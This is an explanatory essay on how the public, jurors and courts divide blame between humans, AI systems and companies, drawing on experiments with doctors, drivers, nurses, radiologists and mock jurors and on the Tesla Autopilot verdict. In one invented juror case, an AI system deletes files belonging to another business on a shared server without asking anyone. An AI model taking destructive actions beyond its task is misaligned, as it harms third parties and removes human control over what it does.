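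The doctor's two errors differ both in whether she acted and in whether the AI made a mistake too, since it was right when she overrode it and wrong when she approved its order. If people blamed her less for the approval, it could be because they saw it as an omission or because they could also blame the AI. The same two explanations are possible for Awad's crashes.

A better comparison would use a case in which the AI correctly flags the bleeding and the doctor ignores the alert. She would again be the only one at fault, but this time for an omission. Researchers could compare this case with the override, keeping the patient, the injury and the AI's performance the same. Mock-juror studies of radiologists who miss an abnormality that an AI has flagged come close to the ignored alert.

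### Approving an AI's mistake

The table puts approval under "failing to act" because the doctor failed to stop the AI's error. Approval could just as easily count as acting, since she read an order for a dangerous dose and clicked a button that sent it to the patient.

The features that mattered to Spranca's participants conflict in this case. Two of them make the doctor's approval look like an act. She physically moved a finger, and the harm would not have happened without her, because the order needed her approval. But participants also gave weight to whether the harm had another obvious cause. The AI chose the dose, which makes her part look more like an omission.

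The hospital could change whether the doctor's error counts as an act or an omission by changing a setting. Suppose the AI's orders now take effect after ten minutes unless she stops them. She looks at the same screen, overlooks the same extra zero and moves on to the next patient. She hasn't clicked anything, and the overdose would have happened even if she had been at lunch. Her error is now an omission by all three features, although she was no more careful than before.

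Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, studied choices like this, in which things change unless someone acts to prevent it. People reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that resulted from action, even when the action had kept things as they were. This suggests the doctor would get more blame for clicking "approve" than for letting the order run, but the scenarios did not include an AI or an overseer. The triage experiments do compare a nurse who has to authorise each score with one who can only step in, but the two arrangements also give her different amounts of control, which could itself affect blame.

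People can accurately describe the same error in more than one way. The patient's lawyer might say the doctor "approved a tenfold overdose", while the doctor's lawyer might say she "did not catch the computer's mistake". *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, found that wording can affect moral judgments. The average effect was moderate (*d* = 0.50) and shrank to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. But those experiments compared descriptions in terms of gains and losses, such as lives saved and lives lost, so they don't show how much the choice between "approved" and "did not catch" would matter.

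*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. In the families' account, the AI acted and any reviewer who saw the case failed to stop it, whereas in the company's account, the reviewers acted and the AI only gave them information. To choose between these accounts, a court would need to know what the reviewers did with the algorithm's output and whether they were free to reject it.

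## Whether the power to intervene is treated as real control

A reviewer at an insurance company may have the right to overturn an algorithm's decision but only a minute to read the patient's file. This is nominal control, a formal power to intervene that the person lacks the time, information or skill to use. If the public treats nominal control as real control, the company can shift blame away from itself and its algorithm by adding a reviewer who catches almost nothing. This would be much less effective if people notice the difference.

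### A manual mode nobody had time to use

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people blame a human more just because an autonomous system has a manual mode, an option that hands control back to the human. People do this even when the human has no time or ability to use it.

In one experiment in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and badly hurts two people. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself, and half read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and how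 liable the owner and the manufacturer were. They condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They also held the manufacturer less liable in that case, though still more liable than the owner. People who owned cars with some self-driving features answered in the same pattern.

Other Norwegian participants read about a surgical robot that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that missed an early cancer, and a stock-picking robot that put a widow's entire fortune into a company hours before it went bankrupt. In each case, participants blamed the human more and the manufacturer or hospital less when there was a manual override, but they still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human.

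The car story leaves some doubt about why participants blamed the owner. An owner whose car had a manual mode could have chosen it before setting off, with plenty of time to think, while the other owner had no such choice. Participants may have blamed the first owner for choosing to let the car drive, even though it was the safer driver, and not for failing to grab the wheel.

In the final experiment, the researchers told 454 Americans about an autonomous car that injured a child. They varied whether the car had an override and whether its AI was as likely as a human to make mistakes or less likely. When the car had an override, participants saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine that the owner could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people accept that the AI is safer in general but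 think the owner would have done better at that particular moment. This is a hindsight judgment, since the owner could only go by average error rates. However, people who already blame the owner may report more causation to match, which weakens the mediation evidence.

People also want the manual control that exposes them to this blame. When the team offered 97 Americans a choice between two autonomous cars, identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more, most wanted the one with the manual mode, even though the car drove better without their help.

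### A driver who could not take over in time

Nobody asked the owner of that car to supervise it. Partly automated cars do need supervision, and Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people excuse a supervisor who is in no state to take over. They recruited 250 people with driving licences. In every version of their story, the car drives itself well for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails, and the car crashes. About 50 people read each of five versions, in which the driver was:

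- paying full attention
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- briefly thinking about dinner
- reading the news for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday

Participants rated the driver's awareness of the situation and ability to take control, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident. They understood that distraction made the driver less aware, and that a less aware driver was less able to take over. But their ratings of ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Neither gap narrowed reliably as the driver became less able to intervene.

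Beckers and colleagues call this a mismatch because they think a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. But many of their participants argued, reasonably, that the driver had chosen to use a partly automated car, should have known it could fail, and was supposed to be watching. A driver who reads the news at the wheel has made herself unable to respond. The law has a similar principle, *actio libera in causa*, under which a drunk driver can't use drunkenness as an excuse because he chose to drink. On this reasoning, the distracted driver's low ability results from the offence, so it shouldn't reduce blame.

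The daydreaming driver is harder to blame on these grounds, because people don't usually decide to let their minds wander, and long periods of monitoring make mind-wandering more likely. Yet participants held the daydreamers about as responsible as the drivers who chose to do something else. The estimated difference was about four points, although the data can't rule out a difference of ten. Participants may not have known how hard monitoring is, since the stories didn't mention it and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partly automated car. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether people would blame drivers less if they knew this.

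Arnestad's participants held the manufacturer most liable, while Beckers's blamed the driver most. The most likely reason is that people have a duty to supervise a partly automated car but not a fully autonomous one. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises two earlier findings that fit this explanation. Zhai and colleagues found that people hold humans less responsible as vehicles become more automated, partly because they think the humans have less control. Other researchers found that people still hold the occupants of fully automated cars somewhat responsible, partly because the occupants should have foreseen that harm was possible. So people take control into account, but they seem to do so crudely.

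### The nurse in, on and out of the loop

The triage experiments with Astra suggest that people judge an overseer's control crudely. In the first, 260 participants each read that the nurse was in, on or out of the loop when Astra misjudged the patient. *In the loop, out of sync* reports that participants held her about equally responsible whether she had to authorise every score (in the loop) or could only step in (on the loop). Her rating fell sharply when she was out of the loop (*d* above 1.39). With a difference that large, a random participant from either of the other groups would rate her more responsible than a random participant from the out-of-the-loop group at least 83% of the time. The ratings of the IT staff and the hospital board also changed when she was out of the loop (*d* above 0.73), presumably upwards.

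The nurse in the loop had more control, and she approved the mistake rather than letting it through. Both should increase her blame, so the lack of a difference suggests that neither mattered much here. A second experiment, with 520 people, found the same general pattern and was probably large enough to detect an omission effect of the usual size (*d* of about 0.45).

That second experiment also varied how well the hospital had designed the system, using two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for "meaningful human control":

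- **Tracking:** the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. If doctors would treat a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained wrist, Astra should too.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its abilities, its limits and its likely effects. Somebody at the hospital should know which patients Astra tends to misjudge.

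Half the participants read about a system that met both conditions, and half about one that did not. Those who read about the second system held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The abstract calls this effect "pronounced", but its statistics imply a *d* of only about 0.3 for the IT staff and 0.4 for the board. Ratings of Astra and the nurse did not differ between the two groups.

The nurse's presence didn't stop participants from holding the hospital board responsible for a badly designed system. But they didn't excuse her for having to work with one, although a nurse has less chance of spotting errors when the system is unpredictable and no colleague understands it. The experiment tests only indirectly whether people consider how much control she really had, because it didn't vary her time or information. Participants may have thought that a nurse should recognise a dying patient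 whatever the computer's score.

### What an overseer's answer can change

The participants who saw no difference between a nurse in the loop and one on the loop may have had good reason. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that these labels do little to clarify who controls what. Someone can be "in the loop" because colleagues keep her informed, without being part of the process that produces the decision.

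Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a stricter way to classify oversight, based on what the human's answers can change. They borrow the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question *w* to an outside source and continue with the answer *f*(*w*). In their version, the outside source is the overseer. A pause counts as a "real query" only if different answers open up different possible outputs. Stopping the program altogether doesn't count as an output. This gives three kinds of oversight, which they illustrate with a program that plans a driver's route:

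| Kind of oversight | Real queries | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None: the human can only let the program finish or stop it | It offers one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final output | It offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver and the program work out destinations, times and stops together |

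In mathematical terms, a system with trivial monitoring computes a function that doesn't depend on the human. Endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the program turns its problem into a single question for the human. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the program may send the human repeated questions.

The nurse is a trivial monitor if she can only approve or block Astra's scores, and she has more control if she can enter a different score. The hospital could describe her as in the loop or on it in either case, so the label doesn't reveal how much control she has. The classification is also limited, because it measures what an overseer could change in principle. A nurse with a free choice of five scores and two seconds to decide would still rank above a trivial monitor who has an hour.

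Chiodo and colleagues address such practical limits separately, listing five places where oversight can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An overseer has little influence over four of these. Even the human failures they list include fatigue and automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it), which job design can make worse.

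Chiodo and colleagues apply the list to the Uber crash in Tempe and point out that the alarm left the safety driver virtually no time to react. But she was supposed to be watching the road before it sounded. We can't tell from a list of everything that went wrong how much of it excuses the driver. Chiodo and colleagues themselves make an exception for overseers who are malicious or seriously negligent.

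They also identify a trade-off. The more often a program consults the human, the more she can influence and understand the result, but the harder it is to work out afterwards whose decision caused the harm. A trivial monitor is easy to blame because she made one visible decision. So the overseer with the least control may also be the one whose part in a failure is easiest to describe to a jury or newspaper reader.

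### What overseers catch

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when something is wrong and enough control to act. Without these, they warn, oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They also cite Green's 2022 critique for the point that effective oversight is sometimes not humanly possible.

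Some of the most striking evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

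| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working product. The early suggestions were all correct, but those in 30% of the later cases were wrong. The figures therefore don't show how many errors radiologists miss in hospitals. But if even very experienced radiologists follow a wrong suggestion more often than not, it is hard to say that one who did so took less care than a reasonable colleague would have.

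Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to reach the right decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. A hospital therefore can't treat the doctor as an independent second check, because an error by the AI makes an error by the doctor more likely. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't consistently help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment on a simpler task, in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

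But overseers don't always defer to the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point. Fewer than 10% of either group showed automation bias, defined as following incorrect advice, while about 45% of each showed algorithm aversion. Overseers can also cause harm by rejecting good advice, and a rule that pushes them to distrust the machine could make this more common.

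Overseers of AI agents have a different problem, because they often have to check long pieces of finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

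Participants failed to fix the hidden error in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Laziness doesn't explain most of the failures, since participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but often this checking couldn't have exposed the error. In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across the study, participants produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it.

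Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Frequent use of AI agents didn't predict success. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, so professionals working on their own software might do better, or they might do worse with far more code to read.

### Overseers who are left with one option

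The public may also judge an overseer differently from how she judges herself. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight, an alarm signalled trouble and the video stopped ten seconds later. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

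Participants who had only one action to choose felt much less morally responsible than the rest. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two, four or six options didn't differ reliably from one another.

Participants with a single option also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine flights. Participants with two options did no better than those with six. So the only design that made the drone safer was also the one that made its overseers feel less responsible. Overseers with one option could still have rejected it, but participants rejected every option in under 2% of all decisions, perhaps because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

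Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains, but warn that designers may be tempted to offer a pseudo-choice. This is a serious worry because two options were enough to make people feel responsible in their study. An organisation could add a second, useless button and get an overseer who feels answerable for the outcome but can't improve it.

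A person who is given one recommended action and can refuse it is in much the same position as a nurse who can only authorise or reject Astra's score. Participants in the drone study felt less responsible in that position, but the public held the in-the-loop nurse as responsible as one on the loop and much more responsible than one outside it. The studies used different tasks and questions, so we can't compare the ratings directly. Still, an overseer could easily go along with a machine, believing that it is making the decisions, and find out after an accident that other people think she was making them.

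### Whether overseers deserve the blame

The best argument for blaming overseers is that they accepted the role and that the prospect of blame keeps them attentive. A hospital pays a nurse to watch for mistakes, for example, and patients rely on her. If overseers could always excuse themselves by saying that monitoring is dull, they would have little reason to do it well.

Accepting the role is a good reason to blame someone who neglects it, such as the safety driver in Tempe. A radiologist who examines an image carefully and still follows a convincing wrong suggestion shouldn't be blamed on that basis, because she agreed to take reasonable care, not to catch errors that most of her colleagues would miss.

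Acceptance also counts for less when the person didn't know what she was accepting or couldn't refuse it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking, before anything goes wrong, whether the person an organisation plans to hold responsible has the authority to stop an action, access to the relevant information, the tools to intervene and the time to use them. Otherwise, responsibility goes to whoever was closest rather than whoever had control. A nurse who takes a job supervising Astra may discover only later that she has forty scores to review and can't see the waiting room. She could complain or resign, but that is a weak basis for blaming her for a death she couldn't have foreseen.

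*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) objects to tying responsibility this closely to control. It argues that in complex systems nobody can always intervene with full knowledge, so a strict standard could leave no one responsible. It proposes judging instead whether the organisation helps people respond well over time, through reviews, correction and praise as well as blame. This is a fair warning against excusing everybody, but it mostly shifts attention to the organisation, which decides whether to provide that help.

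The claim about attentiveness is empirical. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes a social psychology theory that blame evolved to control other people's behaviour and enforce cooperation. For blame to work this way on overseers, the prospect of it has to change how they check, and the change has to catch more errors. Some evidence supports the first condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and one of Dissanayake's participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

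Dissanayake's other results suggest that extra effort isn't enough. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the hidden errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first, but were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% and 91% of cases). They had become better at recognising errors, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Nobody in the study faced punishment, so it shows that overseers can improve considerably without being threatened, but it doesn't compare feedback with blame.

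Alertness may also fade quickly. When a hidden error came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. But if one success is enough to restore trust, remembering that a colleague was punished months ago is unlikely to keep anyone alert through a long shift. Most participants who missed the errors also thought they had checked properly, and blame is a poor deterrent for people who believe that.

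Blaming an overseer can make others less careful, even where it makes the overseer more careful. Arnestad's participants held manufacturers less liable when a manual mode existed. A manufacturer that expects this has less reason to fix the system and more reason to add an override. Similarly, a hospital that expects people to blame the nurse has less reason to cut the number of scores she must review.

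## How jurors turn blame into fault and money

In most of the experiments so far, participants could blame a machine as much as they liked. In court, an AI system is not a legal person, so the verdict form has no line for it. When an AI helps cause a death, jurors have to decide which people or companies were at fault.

This makes it hard to learn from real verdicts what jurors think of AI. If a jury puts 40% of the fault on a nurse, some of that may be blame jurors would have given to Astra if they could. Nguyen and colleagues designed an experiment to detect this "blame leakage", in which blame moves from an AI to a user or victim rather than to the company that deployed it.

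### Taking the AI off the verdict form

The 199 participants, all living in the United States, first learned what counts as legal fault. Each then judged two of four invented cases. In every case, someone had lost $100,000 and was suing both the user of a generative AI system called GenAIZ and the company that built and deployed it:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice, once with GenAIZ and several times with ordinary software, and posts the recordings. A scammer uses one of them to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
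- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows a GenAIZ diet that a friend passed on, along with the friend's own advice to fast. He ignores the system's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to GenAIZ. The company trains the system on it, other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
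- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website. To free up space, it deletes files belonging to a shop that shares the server, whose owner had ignored advice to make backups.

Participants divided the fault three times. They first split 100% of it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. After learning that an AI can't bear legal fault, they split it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how courts turn fault into money and divided it once more while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

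Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI much more often in the manuscript and data-loss cases (40% and 37% of judgments), where the company's system had contributed to the harm, than in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases (16% and 10%). One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it only 20% for leaking the manuscript, because they thought the deployer was responsible for teaching the system not to.

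The form may have encouraged these answers, since it listed the AI beside the other parties and included a question about whether the AI was at fault. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel assigned only slightly more fault to GenAIZ, and the correlations (0.12 and 0.11) could be due to chance. Joo found a clearer link, but she asked about the mind of the AI in the story rather than about everyday AI systems.

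Participants' legal findings followed the path model of blame in one respect. When a participant thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, that party's share of the fault was at least as large in 84% of comparisons in the second phase, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But participants often gave two parties quite different shares even when their answers about both were identical.

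### What the AI's share is worth

Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 20% to the user and 30% to the AI. The judge then explains that the AI can't be at fault, so the juror has to reassign its 30%. The payout depends on who receives that share and on two rules. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the $100,000 by the victim's share of the fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share.

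| Who takes the AI's 30 points | Victim / deployer / user | The victim may recover | Of this, from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | 10 / 70 / 20 | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| All three, in proportion | 14.3 / 57.1 / 28.6 | $85,700 | $57,100 |
| The user | 10 / 40 / 50 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| The victim | 40 / 40 / 20 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

(To spread the points in proportion, divide each of the other shares by 70%.)

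The last column matters when the user has no money, which is more likely than a company having none. The victim then gets only $40,000 if the blame leaks to the user, the same as if it had leaked to the victim. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the whole amount in the third column from the deployer, so leakage to the user would cost the victim nothing. It wouldn't help if the AI's blame had leaked to the victim.

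Other rules are harsher on victims. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, so the victim in this example would lose in all four rows. Leakage hurts victims most under this rule when the juror at first considered them blameless, because a single percentage point of fault costs them $100,000. A common compromise bars recovery only for victims with at least 50% of the fault. If the victim had started at 25%, taking on all of the AI's blame would raise the victim's share to 55% and end the claim. A proportional split would raise it to about 36%, and the victim would recover $64,300.

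Nguyen and colleagues found 97 judgments in which a participant had blamed the AI, and measured leakage against each of the first two rows of the table. In 71 of the 97 (73%), the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the deployer had taken all of the AI's share. The extra fault went only to the victim in 23 judgments, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or the user gained more fault than a proportional split would have given them. This second comparison leaves out two judgments in which the AI had received all of the fault.

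Three participants show how the measures differ. In the manuscript case, all three first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed from the form, the first participant moved its 15 points to the deployer, so nothing leaked. The second raised everyone's share in proportion, which counts as leakage only on the first measure. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, which counts as leakage on both measures, and cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30%.

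The choice between 73% and 27% depends on what kind of party an AI resembles. If it is like an employee, the deployer should take on the AI's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If an AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, the solvent parties should split its share in proportion to their own fault, as American courts usually require. A California court did so in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, where two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%.

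The employee comparison seems better for a system that a company trains and controls, since a bankrupt co-defendant is an independent party and GenAIZ is not. But it doesn't always make the deployer the employer. In the data-loss case, GenAIZ was working for the restaurant owner, who had given it the password and the job, so a juror could reasonably treat him as the employer. Nguyen and colleagues use the deployer absorbing all of the AI's share as a reference point, without insisting that it is right. The 27% is therefore the safer figure for how often jurors push blame onto victims and users, and even that may be somewhat high. Every participant learned that the AI was excluded, so there was no comparison group that answered the question twice without that information, and some people may have changed their minds for other reasons.

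Leakage to victims might also reflect a general suspicion of people who sue. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's research on real civil juries, which found that jurors were suspicious of injured individuals but also held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. In a case against an AI company, the first attitude would favor the company and the second would favor the plaintiff.

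### Whether the money changes the findings

Jurors are supposed to decide fault from the facts and leave the consequences to the judge. But a sympathetic juror who knows that a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing might settle on 49%. Nguyen and colleagues tested how often this happens by teaching two-thirds of their participants a rule with such a cutoff and the rest only rules under which payments change gradually.

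Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold after the participant learned about the cliff, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 (2.3%) crossed them. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. Together they made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold about 4 percentage points more likely, though the true effect could be close to zero.

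Some of the crossings look deliberate. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier reasons. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the figure at which it could have to pay for everyone. This participant assumed that the company had led users to think their manuscripts were safe, although nothing in the case indicated that. None of the participants who explained a crossing mentioned the money.

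Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI, because jurors rarely invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills, and that the European Union's new product liability rules apply joint and several liability to companies liable for the same damage. The main objection is that a deployer barely at fault could have to pay a reckless user's share of the damages. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could slow smaller firms, but think the incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

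The experiment supports them on joint and several liability. Most participants in that group had found the deployer blameless and so had the strongest temptation to change their minds, but only 2 of 68 judgments moved the deployer from no fault to some. The experiment provides much weaker evidence on contributory negligence, because only 14 of the 58 judgments in that group gave the victim a small share of the fault (1% to 20%), the range in which the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to reduce it to zero. Participants also saw their earlier answers each time, which probably made them more consistent than jurors who give only one verdict.

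There is some evidence that real juries assign fault differently when victims above a set share of fault recover nothing. Best and Donohue, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states that bar recovery at 51% or more than in states with no bar. But the study compared existing cases, and the difference may arise partly because victims with weak claims are less likely to go to trial where being found mostly at fault means getting nothing.

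### Radiologists who miss what an AI finds

Nguyen's cases had no professional overseer, but Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues have asked the public to judge radiologists who use AI to read scans.

Their 2025 experiment had 1,334 participants and two malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed a sign of lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had no AI, while others read that an AI had flagged the abnormality or that it had missed it too. Participants answered one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

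A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the brain case again with 282 new participants. The AI flagged the bleed in both versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing what the AI had found. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. The results for the brain case in the two experiments were:

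| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI (2025) | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too (2025) | 50.0% |
| The same, with the AI's error rate (2025) | 34.0% |
| The AI found the bleed (2025) | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once (2026) | 74.7% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice (2026) | 52.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Participants judged it much more harshly when an AI had been right, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls an "AI penalty". In the lung case, too, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 64% to 65% when the AI had missed it or there was no AI.

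Radiologists got little protection from blame when an AI made the same mistake. The drop from 56.3% to 50.0% could easily be due to chance, and there was almost no difference in the lung case. Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions from a system they trusted, but a radiologist misled in this way would probably get about as much sympathy as one who was working alone.

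An earlier experiment was more reassuring for doctors who follow AI. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes a survey of 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. The doctor in that scenario was choosing a treatment, which leaves room to weigh the AI's reasons, whereas a bleed is either on the scan or not.

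Disclosing the AI's error rates made participants more lenient toward radiologists. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, some participants learned that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong (its "false omission rate"). Of these participants, 34.0% sided with the patient in the brain case and 56.4% in the lung case. Xi and Shroff report that disclosure also helped radiologists when the AI had found the abnormality and participants learned that half of its alarms were false.

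Bernstein's explanation is that people think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This makes sense for the AI with many false alarms, because a radiologist who has seen it be wrong half the time has good reason to doubt it. It fits the other group less well, because that radiologist had agreed with the AI, and an error rate of 1% makes the AI look excellent. Participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been very hard to see if such a good system missed it. If so, they were using the error rate to judge whether a careful radiologist could have done better, which is what the law requires of them.

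Reading the scan twice removed almost all of the penalty, although it didn't change the patient's outcome. Participants may have seen the second reading as a sign of care, or they may have given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also missed the abnormality.

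Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that these attitudes give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". A radiologist who defers to an AI's false alarm sends a healthy patient for more tests, which are costly and worrying but unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Hospitals could ask for two readings of every scan, but this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

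### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known real verdict dividing fault between a driver and the maker of a driving system came from a federal jury in Miami in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV whose occupants, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

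Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported that the jury found the company 33% to blame. That left most of the fault with McGee, who had already settled with the victims.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's third came to about $43 million. According to CBT News, $19.5 million of that was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. The division of fault determined less than a fifth of what the company owed.

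The split of fault could still affect the punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) describes a pre-trial agreement that limits them to three times compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own $43 million share, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the full $129 million, which would leave the $200 million punitive award under the limit. On Tesla's reading, every point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee also lowered the limit on punitive damages.

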